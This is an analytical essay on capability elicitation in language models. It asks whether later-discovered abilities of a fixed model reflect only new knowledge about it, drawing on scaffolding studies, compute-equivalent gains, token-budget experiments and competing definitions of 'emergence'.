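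An elicitation surprise is by definition about our knowledge, because it is the discovery that a model can do more than its evaluators believed. But a change in the model could still have caused the surprise. If a friend greets you in fluent Portuguese, you learn that you were wrong about which languages your friend speaks, whether the friend grew up with Portuguese or took lessons last year. So the claim that nothing except our knowledge changed is worth testing.

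### Whether the weights stayed the same

Fine-tuning makes the first premise false as stated, because the network that succeeds has weights $\theta'$ instead of $\theta$. One can repair the argument by counting the fine-tuning as part of the method $m$, so that the argument is still about $\theta$. The argument then depends on how much the training added, which measures such as EDL are meant to estimate, and on whether the budget allows that much.

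Outsiders often can't tell whether a hosted model has stayed the same since release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times. DeepSeek recorded the upgrade to its V2.5 model in its public changelog, but someone who compared an old result with a new one by name alone would have attributed the results of two models to one.

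Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine companies disclose about the models they serve. All nine offer model names that include a date or other version label. Five document how to request a particular version and stay with it, and two list the versions their general names currently point to. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests is the one described in the safety documents. One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind the scores.

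These results cover only what companies disclose. The researchers had no way to check how often companies change weights without saying so. Many unannounced changes, such as a new filter or a different rule for routing requests, leave the weights alone. Those changes would break the assumption of fixed conditions rather than the assumption of fixed weights.

Outsiders can gather some evidence of whether $\theta$ has changed, because some services return the logarithms of the token probabilities along with the answer. When the same prompt is sent repeatedly, a change in $\theta$ should shift these numbers, but they also vary slightly when nothing has changed, so detecting a change requires a statistical test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) develops one. It has limited use because only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, return the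 numbers.

It is easy to verify that a model with public weights has not changed since release, but users of a hosted model have to rely on the company's word. That is usually good enough when the company names a fixed version, but much weaker evidence when it gives only a product name.

### Abilities that depend on the surroundings

If a locksmith changes the lock on a door, a key that had the power to open it loses that power, even though the key itself hasn't changed. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick used this example in 2003 to argue that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that two identical objects can differ in them because their surroundings differ. Her argument is relevant to models if capabilities are dispositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions lists "capability" among the words used for them.

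Suppose a model can break into a company's servers through a flaw in their software. Once the company repairs the flaw, the model can't get in. Conversely, if a company installs faulty software a year after a model's release, every existing copy of the model gains an ability. In both cases the weights $\theta$ stay the same, so what the model can do seems to depend on more than $\theta$ and a fixed range of conditions.

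Philosophers disagree about the key. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, disputes McKitrick's definition and all six of her examples, and lists Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis among those who hold that every disposition is intrinsic. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) discusses an idea it credits to C. B. Martin, that dispositions can come in pairs, in which two things are each disposed to respond to the other and produce the response together. On this view, the key is disposed to turn locks with pins of a certain shape, and locks of that shape are disposed to turn for the key. The locksmith removed the lock but didn't change the key's disposition. Likewise, the company removed the flaw, but the model can still exploit flaws of that type.

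The ordinary statement "It can open this door" was true on Monday and false on Wednesday, whether or not extrinsic dispositions exist. For models, this means the task has to be described carefully. The second premise can fail if the description refers to a particular thing that can change, such as one company's servers. The objection doesn't apply if the description refers to something fixed, such as servers with a specified flaw or the 600 questions in MultiArith.

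Tools built after release are harder for the argument to account for. Suppose a laboratory publishes a chemistry simulator in March, and in June somebody connects it to a model released in January. The model can now predict the yield of reactions it used to get wrong, yet no condition available in January included the simulator. A defender of the argument could widen the range of conditions to include every tool anyone will ever build, but then every model would have every capability, as with an unlimited budget.

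A better reply is that the new ability belongs to the combined system of model and simulator, which did not exist until June. The model contributes the ability to write valid requests and interpret the results, which it already had in January. If this is right, the model did not change, but something besides knowledge did.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives this reply some mathematical support. The problem is to decide whether one can drive from $s$ to $t$ on a map of $N$ junctions joined by one-way streets. The model only answers questions of the form "Is there a street from $u$ to $v$?", which it can do by looking up one entry in a table. A scaffold keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, uses the model to find the streets leading out of each one, and adds the new junctions to the list until it reaches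 $t$ or has no junctions left to check. It needs at most $N^2$ questions and memory proportional to $N$.

The whole search is hard even though each question in it is easy. A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps each time it runs. If the complexity class NL does not fit inside the class TC⁰, as is widely believed, then no such network whose size is polynomial in the length of the input can solve the problem for every map by itself. This holds even if the network first writes a chain of thought whose length is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. So a system can solve problems that the model inside it cannot solve alone.

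The theorem is less relevant to today's reasoning models than this may suggest, because they write long chains of thought. In one of the paper's experiments, on 20-step arithmetic problems, a model that had learned to write out at least 19 of the steps did as well without the scaffold as with it. The model in the theorem also does so little that a printed table could replace it, and nobody would credit such a model with finding the route.

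A more realistic experiment used the small model Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. On its own, the model solved about 31% of the test problems. In a scaffold where 64 calls proposed solutions and 21 more combined them in stages, it solved 43.6%. Gai and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on transcripts of scaffolded runs, hoping it would learn to do everything in one go, but its score levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. Because the scaffold contained no mathematics, it is equally fair to credit the 43.6% to the whole system or to call it a latent capability of Qwen3-1.7B within a budget of 85 calls. People who disagree about which description is right can still agree on every fact here, provided they state the budget.

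If a model's score rises above what its old inputs allowed, its surroundings must have supplied new information, a test Yi Liu (2026) gives in *LLM Capability Limits*. Suppose two customers ask an assistant "Has my parcel arrived?" and the right answer is yes for one and no for the other. The model receives the same input both times, so it gives yes the same probability, and its average accuracy can't exceed 50% however long it reasons. Connecting it to the tracking database removes that limit.

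Yi Liu treats reasoning, search and extra computation as ways of realising what a system already supports, and new evidence and tools as ways of changing what it supports. Document retrieval can belong to the first group, when a program picks out the relevant page from a file the model already had, or to the second, when it fetches this morning's news.

### Measuring gains in training computation

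The third premise, that the new method lies within the admissible range, depends on what the method itself adds. The survey by Davidson and colleagues is useful for testing this premise because it covers many methods and expresses their benefits in a single unit. Its cases date from 2020 to 2023, and the models are now obsolete.

The unit is the compute-equivalent gain, $C'/C$. Here $C$ is the computation used to train a model, and $C'$ is an estimate of the training computation it would have needed to perform as well without the new method as it does with it.

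Toolformer, for instance, took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$, a little over 20 times as many, yet Toolformer beat it on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Since Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than matching it, the gain is more than 20.

A large gain can come from a sentence in the prompt that brings out a skill the model already had, or from a tool that supplies the answers. The ratio can be the same in both cases, so one has to look at what each method contributed. Davidson and colleagues grouped their cases by technique. The last column of the table sorts seven of those cases by where the ability came from.

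| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | What came from outside the model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | over 26 | A few solved examples | Discovery |
| Chain of thought | over 9 | Examples with the steps written out | Discovery |
| Search agent (LATS) | over 10 | A search program and the results of running code | Mixture |
| Verification | over 26 | A second network that rates 100 solutions | Mixture |
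| InstructGPT | over 3,900 | Training on human demonstrations and preferences | Mixture |
| WebGPT | over 13 | Web pages, and training on people's browsing | Mostly addition |
| Toolformer | over 20 | A calculator, a search engine and other tools, and training to use them | Mostly addition |

The two prompting methods fit the argument best. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters did better with solved examples than the 175-billion-parameter model without any. A few examples can show a network what sort of answer somebody wants but can't teach it to read. On two other tests, though, the gain from examples was only about 2. The figure for chain of thought comes mainly from PaLM, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with results from more recent models.

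LATS is a program that searches through a tree of possible answers. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a set of programming exercises. The search considered five candidates at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each, so it could use about 80 times as much computation per answer as a single call. The model also received the results of running its code, which gave it new information that rewording the question could not have provided.

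Verification is a mixture for another reason. The original model wrote all 100 candidates, so it could already produce any correct solution among them. But a separate network, trained on attempts at 7,500 other problems, had to pick that solution out, and the whole procedure used 200 times as much computation per answer. Whether a budget includes this method depends on whether it allows checkers.

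InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Its figure of 3,900 is the product of a factor of 30 for training on demonstrations and a factor of 130 for training on people's preferences. The figure is based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what the training rewarded, and Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic. On many standard tests, the model did not improve at all. It probably learned mostly which answers people want, but its weights did change, and nobody can say how much was new without measuring the training.

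With Toolformer, a calculator does the arithmetic, so the ability to multiply large numbers came from outside the model. Tools did not always help, since access to a translation system brought no significant improvement in translation. WebGPT answers questions using a web browser. Its figure of 13 compares amounts of training data, since learning from eight times as many human demonstrations helped more than moving from 13 to 175 billion parameters, so it doesn't measure how much the browser helped.

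Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure. They relied on experiments by the methods' inventors, who may have chosen tests that favored their methods. In some comparisons the larger model had received too little training for its size, which makes the gain look bigger. When a model can't do a task at all without tools, such as operating laboratory equipment, no amount of training computation would let it match the enhanced system, so the ratio is meaningless.

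### Gains on recent models

The best recent evidence on fixed models comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It measures the effect of simply letting a model write more. The researchers tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in the same scaffold. Each model could submit an answer, keep working and submit again.

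| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The averages also combine runs with and without feedback from the software on whether each submission was right. This feedback gives the model outside information, and on Humanity's Last Exam the gain was 15.5 points with it and 8.3 without.

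Even the 8.3 needs a qualification, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. Using the score therefore assumes that somebody can recognise the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. But they deliberately kept their methods simple, and they describe the results as a lower bound on what such methods can bring out.

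Results on cybersecurity tests also depend on the token limit. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that about 8% of the institute's narrower hacking tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. On longer simulated attacks, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill.

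Changing the scaffold can also make a large difference, but it is hard to hold everything else constant. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on questions that require searching the web and reading files. The largest difference for a single model was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, excluding runs spoiled by a software defect. With those runs included, the difference was 14 points. The lowest-scoring scaffold had a web browser instead of the search function and text editor that the other two had, so the tools may account for some of the 28 points.

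Differences between models can also be mistaken for effects of the scaffold. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed between 33.6% and 53.6% of a set of software problems, depending on the scaffold. But Anthropic released two models under that name, in June and October 2024, so different weights may explain part of the range. The survey's narrower range for newer models, 73.2% to 77.6%, also combines two models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. It is still unclear whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. Starace predicted that they would, but found that the most capable Anthropic model gained the most on the harder questions.

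Models with public weights avoid the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports on three of them, each run under three scaffolds on the same 642 programming tasks. It also shows that a scaffold can lower a score for reasons unrelated to the model. Two of the scaffolds supplied a copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, that differed from the one the grading software used, and the grader crashed in 13 runs as a result.

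Different scaffolds also succeed on different problems. *ReCreate* (2026) reports that five scaffolds around one fixed model solved 184 software issues between them. The best scaffold solved 147, and only 52 were solved under all five. Some of the 37 that the best scaffold missed may have been solved by luck, since five runs of the same scaffold would also solve more between them than one run does.

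Sometimes the scaffold seems to supply the ability. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that averaged 48.8% on four tests without one. With the best scaffold, it beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four. It scored close to 100% on one of them, BigToM, which tests reasoning about what people believe. That test has an explicit shortcut that a program can exploit every time. If the stronger model found the shortcut and wrote it into the scaffold, the small model had less reasoning to do.

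A case from 2026 comes close to the kind of surprise the argument is about. The LongCoT paper introduced a set of problems made up of many linked steps, and reported that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, solved 38.7% of the smaller version of the test. The paper also tested a recursive language model (RLM), a scaffold in which the model writes code that splits up a problem and hands the parts to further model calls. The model often did worse with this scaffold than alone, and the paper concluded that models would need training to use it for such problems.

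Zhang and Khattab doubted this in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*. With their own version of the scaffold, GPT-5.2 reached 50.6%, though its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. They saw in the records of the failed runs that the model kept trying to solve parts of problems by brute force until it ran out of time, and seldom checked the answers it got back. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read the records overnight and write advice. With the advice in the prompt, the score rose to 65.6%.

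Nobody retrained the model, so the original conclusion that it needed training was wrong. But the higher score reflects added help as well as the discovery of an existing ability. The advice described the structure of the problems and worked through an invented example. Claude Code wrote it after reading attempts at the same test that GPT-5.2 then retook, so the score on fresh problems might be lower. On the logic and chess problems, the scaffold raised the model's scores by letting it run solver programs. The improvement required both the advice and the scaffold. When Zhang and Khattab gave GPT-5.2 similar advice without the scaffold, it generally did worse than with the ordinary prompt.

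### Finding a method or inventing one

Even where the three premises hold, "only knowledge changed" can sound inaccurate. Writing LATS created a new program. *ReCreate* describes human-made scaffolds as samples from a "vast design space", and people who come up with good designs, such as engineers, usually get credit for inventing them.

Every prompt and every program is a string of characters. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, it was already true that its weights would get a certain score with a certain string, and somebody later learned which string. A defender of the view that only knowledge changes after release can cite this, but the same reasoning would turn all inventions into discoveries. It was true in 1600 that a certain arrangement of boiler, cylinder and piston would pump water out of a mine, and people still had to invent the steam engine.

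A piano is perhaps a better comparison. A pianist can play a new sonata on a piano built fifty years earlier. The piano has not changed and could have produced the same notes the year before, yet it would be strange to say that the composer had discovered something about it. Similarly, the inventiveness behind an elaborate scaffold is no evidence that the model changed, but it does undermine the idea that the skill was already complete in the weights and only had to be noticed.

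Methods vary greatly in how much of the performance they supply. Plain encouragement is at one extreme. Goedecke, in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, writes that recent models often give up on hard mathematics because they underrate their own abilities, and that they need to be urged on. This is a commentator's impression, not an experimental result. If it is right, the proof must come from the model, because the encouragement contains no mathematics. The street-map scaffold is at the other extreme, since it does all the searching.

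To test whether a capability comes from the model or the method, one can keep the method and change the model. If a much weaker model does nearly as well in the same scaffold, most of the performance comes from the scaffold. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more than smaller ones, so by this test its gains depend on the model.

Sometimes nobody discovers or invents anything, and somebody just pays for a longer run. For example, testers already knew that more tokens could help when AISI allowed 50 million for a single task. Whether such a result reveals a latent capability depends on whether the budget is set in tokens or dollars. $L_B$ stays constant under a token budget but rises under a dollar budget as computation gets cheaper, even though the weights are the same and nobody has learned a new method. A dollar budget therefore doesn't provide the fixed range of conditions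 that the argument needs.

### Where the argument succeeds

When a model succeeds at a task some time after release, the thesis that only knowledge changed holds if four conditions are met. First, the weights are the same, meaning the same files or a version the company has kept unchanged. Second, the task doesn't refer to anything in the world that has changed since release. Third, people could have run the method on the day of release, within a set limit on bits and tokens. Fourth, what the method adds is too small or too unrelated to the task to account for the ability by itself. "Knowledge" here has to include knowing how to do something, so a new prompt or a short program counts as knowledge once somebody has written it down.

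The "step by step" result meets these conditions, if one accepts OpenAI's version name as evidence about the weights. GPT-3's gains from solved examples also meet them. The extra success on Humanity's Last Exam without feedback does too, provided the budget includes someone who can recognise a right answer. GPT-5.2's improvement on LongCoT meets them in part, because some of it came from solver programs and from advice based on the same test. Toolformer's arithmetic does not meet them, and neither would a January model's success with a simulator from March. In those two cases people learned that the model could use the tool, but they had also given it something it did not have before.

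## What "emergence" means and whether the word fits

When a released model does something its first testers missed, people often say the ability has emerged. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, count at least four uses of "emergent" in research on language models alone, and the science of complex systems has others. Each use involves comparing two things, and whether a late discovery counts as emergence depends largely on which things are compared.

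### A whole and its parts

In its oldest sense, "emergence" means that a system behaves in ways that are hard to explain by studying its parts separately. It would be hard to work out how an ant colony behaves by watching single ants, and CSET gives market prices as another example. A car is not emergent in this sense, because someone who knows how the parts fit together can explain the whole. Neural networks are more like the colony, because what they can do depends on billions of weights that mean little individually. In this sense all of a model's abilities are emergent, including those its developers expected and tested on the first day.

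Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives a more exact definition. Take a system whose parts change according to some rule. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. Bedau's example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment earlier, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Does a certain five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, keep growing forever? The rule and the starting pattern fix the answer, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find it is to run the game. (The pattern stops growing after 1,103 steps.)

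Bedau argues that weak emergence doesn't depend on what anyone knows, because even a being that could calculate far faster than we can would still have to go through the steps. Some philosophers, including Wilson, reply that a definition based on what one can derive is still about knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* tries to answer this objection.

For a language model, the rule is the network's arithmetic, and the outside conditions are the prompt and any random numbers used to pick tokens. Nobody has a general way to find out how a model will answer without running it, so its score on a test is probably weakly emergent. If so, it was already weakly emergent on the day of release. Weak emergence, like a latent capability, exists whether or not anyone has found it, so an ability of a fixed model can't emerge in Bedau's sense six months later.

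### Larger and smaller models

AI researchers mostly use "emergence" to mean scale emergence, following *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". CSET points out that this definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though Wei and Tay's paper treats both as essential. Definitions that include suddenness are still common, for instance in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

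The usual example of emergence is three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters, although by these figures a model of that size got more than nine in ten additions wrong.

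A model's abilities depend on more than its size. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the architecture. PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and without the architectural changes they had suggested. But on 14 other tasks, a PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two models more than twice its size stayed near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training data and details of its design may explain this. All these comparisons are between different networks with different weights.

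### Earlier and later in training

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) defines emergence by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. An ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition covers both larger models and a single model at later stages of training, because both usually have a lower loss.

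When an ability emerges during training can depend on chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), abilities such as copying a string appeared abruptly when the network learned which earlier tokens to draw on, and the timing varied with the random starting weights. Transplanting these learned patterns into a copy of the model saved earlier in training made the ability appear there too. The transplant adds something the later network had learned, so it is closer to supplying a missing part than to eliciting a capability that was already there.

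A study of image generators comes closer to elicitation. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small models to turn descriptions into 32-by-32-pixel pictures. The training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, which the models had never seen.

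The researchers used three methods to test copies of the model saved throughout training. First, they gave each copy an ordinary prompt describing a small blue circle. Second, they exaggerated the colour in the description, for example by changing the mix of red, green and blue from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Third, they altered the numbers inside the model along the direction that represents a concept such as blue.

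In all five training runs, exaggerating the colour and altering the internal numbers both began to work at about step 6,000. The ordinary prompt began to work at about step 8,000 in some runs and never worked in others.

Around step 6,000, the model's weights changed in a way that gave it a new ability. By step 7,000 it had the ability, but whether it drew a small blue circle depended on how the researchers asked. If they had stopped training there and released the model, testers using ordinary prompts would have reported a failure, then been surprised when someone succeeded by exaggerating the blue in the prompt. The exaggerated prompt adds so little information that it can hardly have taught the model anything.

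The gap can last a long time. On photographs of celebrities, ordinary prompts for women with hats still failed after 2 million steps, while altering the internal numbers began to work at around 500,000. Park and colleagues think a model learns to vary a concept independently before it learns to connect that concept to the description. As support, they took the part of the network that processes descriptions from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier copies, and ordinary prompts then worked from about the same step as the other two methods. Most of their evidence comes from very simple pictures, and they offer the general claim about generative models as a hypothesis.

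### What an observer expected

Some definitions refer to the person watching. In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, complained that researchers who simulate living things were calling almost anything unexpected emergent. They proposed a test with three conditions:

1. A designer builds the system by describing local interactions in one language.
2. An observer who fully knows the design describes the system's overall behaviour in another language.
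3. The link between the two is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid, passes the test. On a black cell it paints the cell white and turns left, and on a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, it starts building a regular "highway" that goes on indefinitely. A wall-following robot with one rule for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles fails, because anyone who knows the two rules can easily deduce that it will follow walls.

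Simulated birds that flock together passed the test for emergence in 1987. Ronald and colleagues suggest that they might not pass now, even though they still follow the same three steering rules, because the technique has become so common in computer graphics that it no longer surprises observers.

*On Complexity and Emergence* calls this a fault in the test and prefers a definition that applies whether or not the observer is still surprised. *The Machine as Data* (2015) also objects to relying on a subjective judgement. Ronald and colleagues partly anticipated the complaint. They say that people are easily surprised, so what matters is how hard the link is for the observer to see, and they suggest writing down expectations in advance.

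### One model, two dates

An elicitation surprise involves a single model and what people knew about it at two dates.

| What people compare | Example | Do the weights differ? |
|---|---|---|
| A whole and its parts | A network and its individual units | No |
| A larger and a smaller model | Addition with 175 billion and 6 billion parameters | Yes |
| A later and an earlier stage of training | Small blue circles at steps 7,000 and 5,000 | Yes |
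| An outcome and an observer's expectations | Langton's ant | They need not |
| What people knew about one model at two dates | Text-davinci-002 before and after "Let's think step by step" | No |

The closest match is the comparison with an observer's expectations, but it isn't exact. Ronald and colleagues require an observer who knows the design and still can't see how it leads to the behaviour. Anyone who knows that a language model generates each token from the preceding text can see fairly easily why writing out the steps helps with arithmetic, much as they can with the robot and the wall. It is much harder to see why training a network to predict text should enable it to do arithmetic at all. Under this test, the arithmetic would therefore probably count as emergent, but the improvement from the prompt would not. An evaluator's surprise would not count either if it arose only because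 nobody had tried giving the model a calculator.

The senses overlap in Wei and colleagues' list. They also call a technique emergent if it brings no benefit until a model is large enough, and they include the prompt "Let's think step by step", with a threshold of 175 billion parameters. This result is an example of scale emergence when we compare models of different sizes, and of elicitation surprise when we compare what people knew about one model before and after Kojima and colleagues tried the prompt.

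Some scaling curves show expressed rather than latent capability. Let $\theta_N$ be the weights of a model with $N$ parameters. A published curve shows scores from the methods somebody tried, which is at best the expressed capability $E_t^g(\theta_N, \tau)$. A claim about what larger models can do is about their latent capability $L_B(\theta_N, \tau)$. If the curve jumps, the larger model may have an ability that the smaller one lacks, or the method may work only on larger models.

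The model size at which an ability like addition appears can depend heavily on the method, not just the task. With a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add numbers of four to five digits. LaMDA models fine-tuned to write out intermediate results benefited from doing so on eight-digit addition starting at 40 million parameters, less than a four-thousandth of the size. This doesn't prove that small models had the ability all along, because fine-tuning on addition may teach addition.

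*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) makes use of this dependence. It measures how the point $T$ on the scaling curve at which an ability appears shifts with the number of fine-tuning examples $D$, and fits the formula

$$T(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

Extrapolating down to the few examples in a prompt predicts when the ability will appear without fine-tuning. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can bring out abilities that smaller models have but don't show, and suggests that "emergence" may partly reflect how people test models.

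### Whether the examples in the prompt explain it

Many of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list appeared when the prompt contained solved examples. Researchers call a model's use of such examples in-context learning. According to Rogers and Luccioni, Lu and colleagues studied 18 language models and found that in-context learning could explain most of their supposedly emergent abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues' conclusion that these abilities are "not truly emergent" but come from in-context learning together with memory and linguistic knowledge. As Krakauer and colleagues describe the argument, models get predictably better at using examples as they grow, and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow instructions) they also get better at following the prompt.

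If this is right, a jump on a reasoning test may just mean that the larger model is better at working out from the examples what to do, not that it has gained a separate reasoning ability. But the skill of using examples also needs an explanation. Rogers and Luccioni cite work by Chan and colleagues suggesting that this skill appears only when the training data has a similar structure to the prompts.

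None of this affects whether elicitation surprises happen. If a fixed model does far more with examples in its prompt than its evaluators thought possible, they have learned something about the model, whatever the mechanism. Learning from examples also can't explain the effect of "Let's think step by step", since that prompt contained no examples, though training to follow instructions may have helped.

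### Sudden jumps and how people score tests

The best-known criticism of scale emergence is about scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that models improve smoothly with size and that strict scoring rules make the improvement look sudden. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability $p$, and the score counts only answers in which all $L$ digits are right, then

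$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L.$$

For three-digit addition, suppose that every answer has three digits and that errors in different digits are independent. The scores that Krakauer and colleagues cite then imply the following:

| Parameters | Whole answer right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The score for whole answers rises by about 6 points per doubling in size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 19 points per doubling between 13 and 175 billion, which looks like a sharp acceleration. Accuracy per digit rises by about 19 points per doubling over the first range and about 13 over the second, so by that measure progress slows. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is not strictly true, and some of the sums have four digits, but neither detail changes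 the general pattern.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting how many characters would have to change to correct each one, the jumps disappeared. Larger tests also showed that small models scored above zero even under strict scoring. A model that is right 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting every question wrong on a 50-question test. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

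Wei and colleagues had warned in their original paper that exact matching could disguise gradual progress. Wei later replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people usually want exact answers. If you ask for 15 + 23, you want 38, and partial credit for 37 has little point. Wei also shows a task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, on which even a smooth measure of error has a kink that would have been hard to predict. Rogers and Luccioni object that there are too few model sizes to tell whether any curve is really sharp, since many results skip from 13 billion to 70 billion and then to more than 150 billion parameters.

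More recent evidence suggests that scoring can't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found the same tipping point on multiple-choice exams when it replaced accuracy with the probability a model gave to the right answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting weights fell into separate clusters on addition, even on a continuous measure of error. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time during training. Schaeffer and colleagues probably explain many of the jumps that people noticed in 2022, especially in arithmetic, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

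The criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues, which is based on scoring the same outputs with a different metric, doesn't apply to elicitation surprise. For example, text-davinci-002's MultiArith score rose under the same scoring rule because the model wrote different answers. Changing the metric would not make the wrong answers in the baseline correct.

Scoring can still affect how big a surprise is. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole task about 11% of the time. If a better prompt raises its success on each step to 95%, the completion rate rises to about 60%. An evaluator who had measured the steps separately would have known that the model was close. A surprise can also occur without any new method, when an evaluator discovers that a faulty scoring rule rejected correct answers.

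### Whether to keep the word

There is a reasonable case for calling late discoveries emergent. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) notes that people often connect emergence with an observer's surprise, so letting the term depend on what people know fits common usage. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (Abrahão and Zenil, 2021) gives a mathematical version in which the same phenomenon can be emergent for one observer and reducible for another who knows more. Rogers and Luccioni also find a meaning in AI research that is close to elicitation surprise, in which a property is emergent as long as the developers were unaware of it, even if they trained the model for it.

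Rogers and Luccioni don't recommend this usage. By that standard, they say, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what data exists on the web. If "emergent" means only that a model learned something in training, they think "learned" would do. If it means that a model can do something without having seen any relevant data, they say that nobody has shown this, and Rogers adds in *A sanity check on emergent properties* that researchers have no method for showing it. Models have since proved theorems that had no known proof, so they are not just repeating memorised answers. But they had seen plenty of other mathematics, so these proofs don't show that a model can do something without relevant data.

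Krakauer and colleagues object for a different reason. For them, emergence requires a new and shorter description of a system that still predicts what it will do. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without following each molecule. Suddenness and surprise are neither necessary nor sufficient. Krakauer and colleagues would not call it emergence if a failing computer program worked perfectly once somebody added the last missing loop.

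Krakauer and colleagues' idea also differs from Bedau's definition, as the Game of Life shows. A glider is a pattern of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. This short description predicts its behaviour indefinitely, so the glider fits Krakauer and colleagues' idea well. It fits Bedau's definition poorly, because one hardly needs a simulation to know where it will be. The R pentomino fits Bedau's definition better, because no comparably short description predicts its behaviour and one has to simulate it. So even researchers who use "emergence" in its older scientific sense don't all mean the same thing by it.

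Krakauer and colleagues would want evidence from inside a language model's network before accepting that it shows emergence. One possible example is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. They are cautious even about this example, because another study found something more like a large collection of rules of thumb. A better score after a new prompt wouldn't meet their standard, since it doesn't show how the network is organised.

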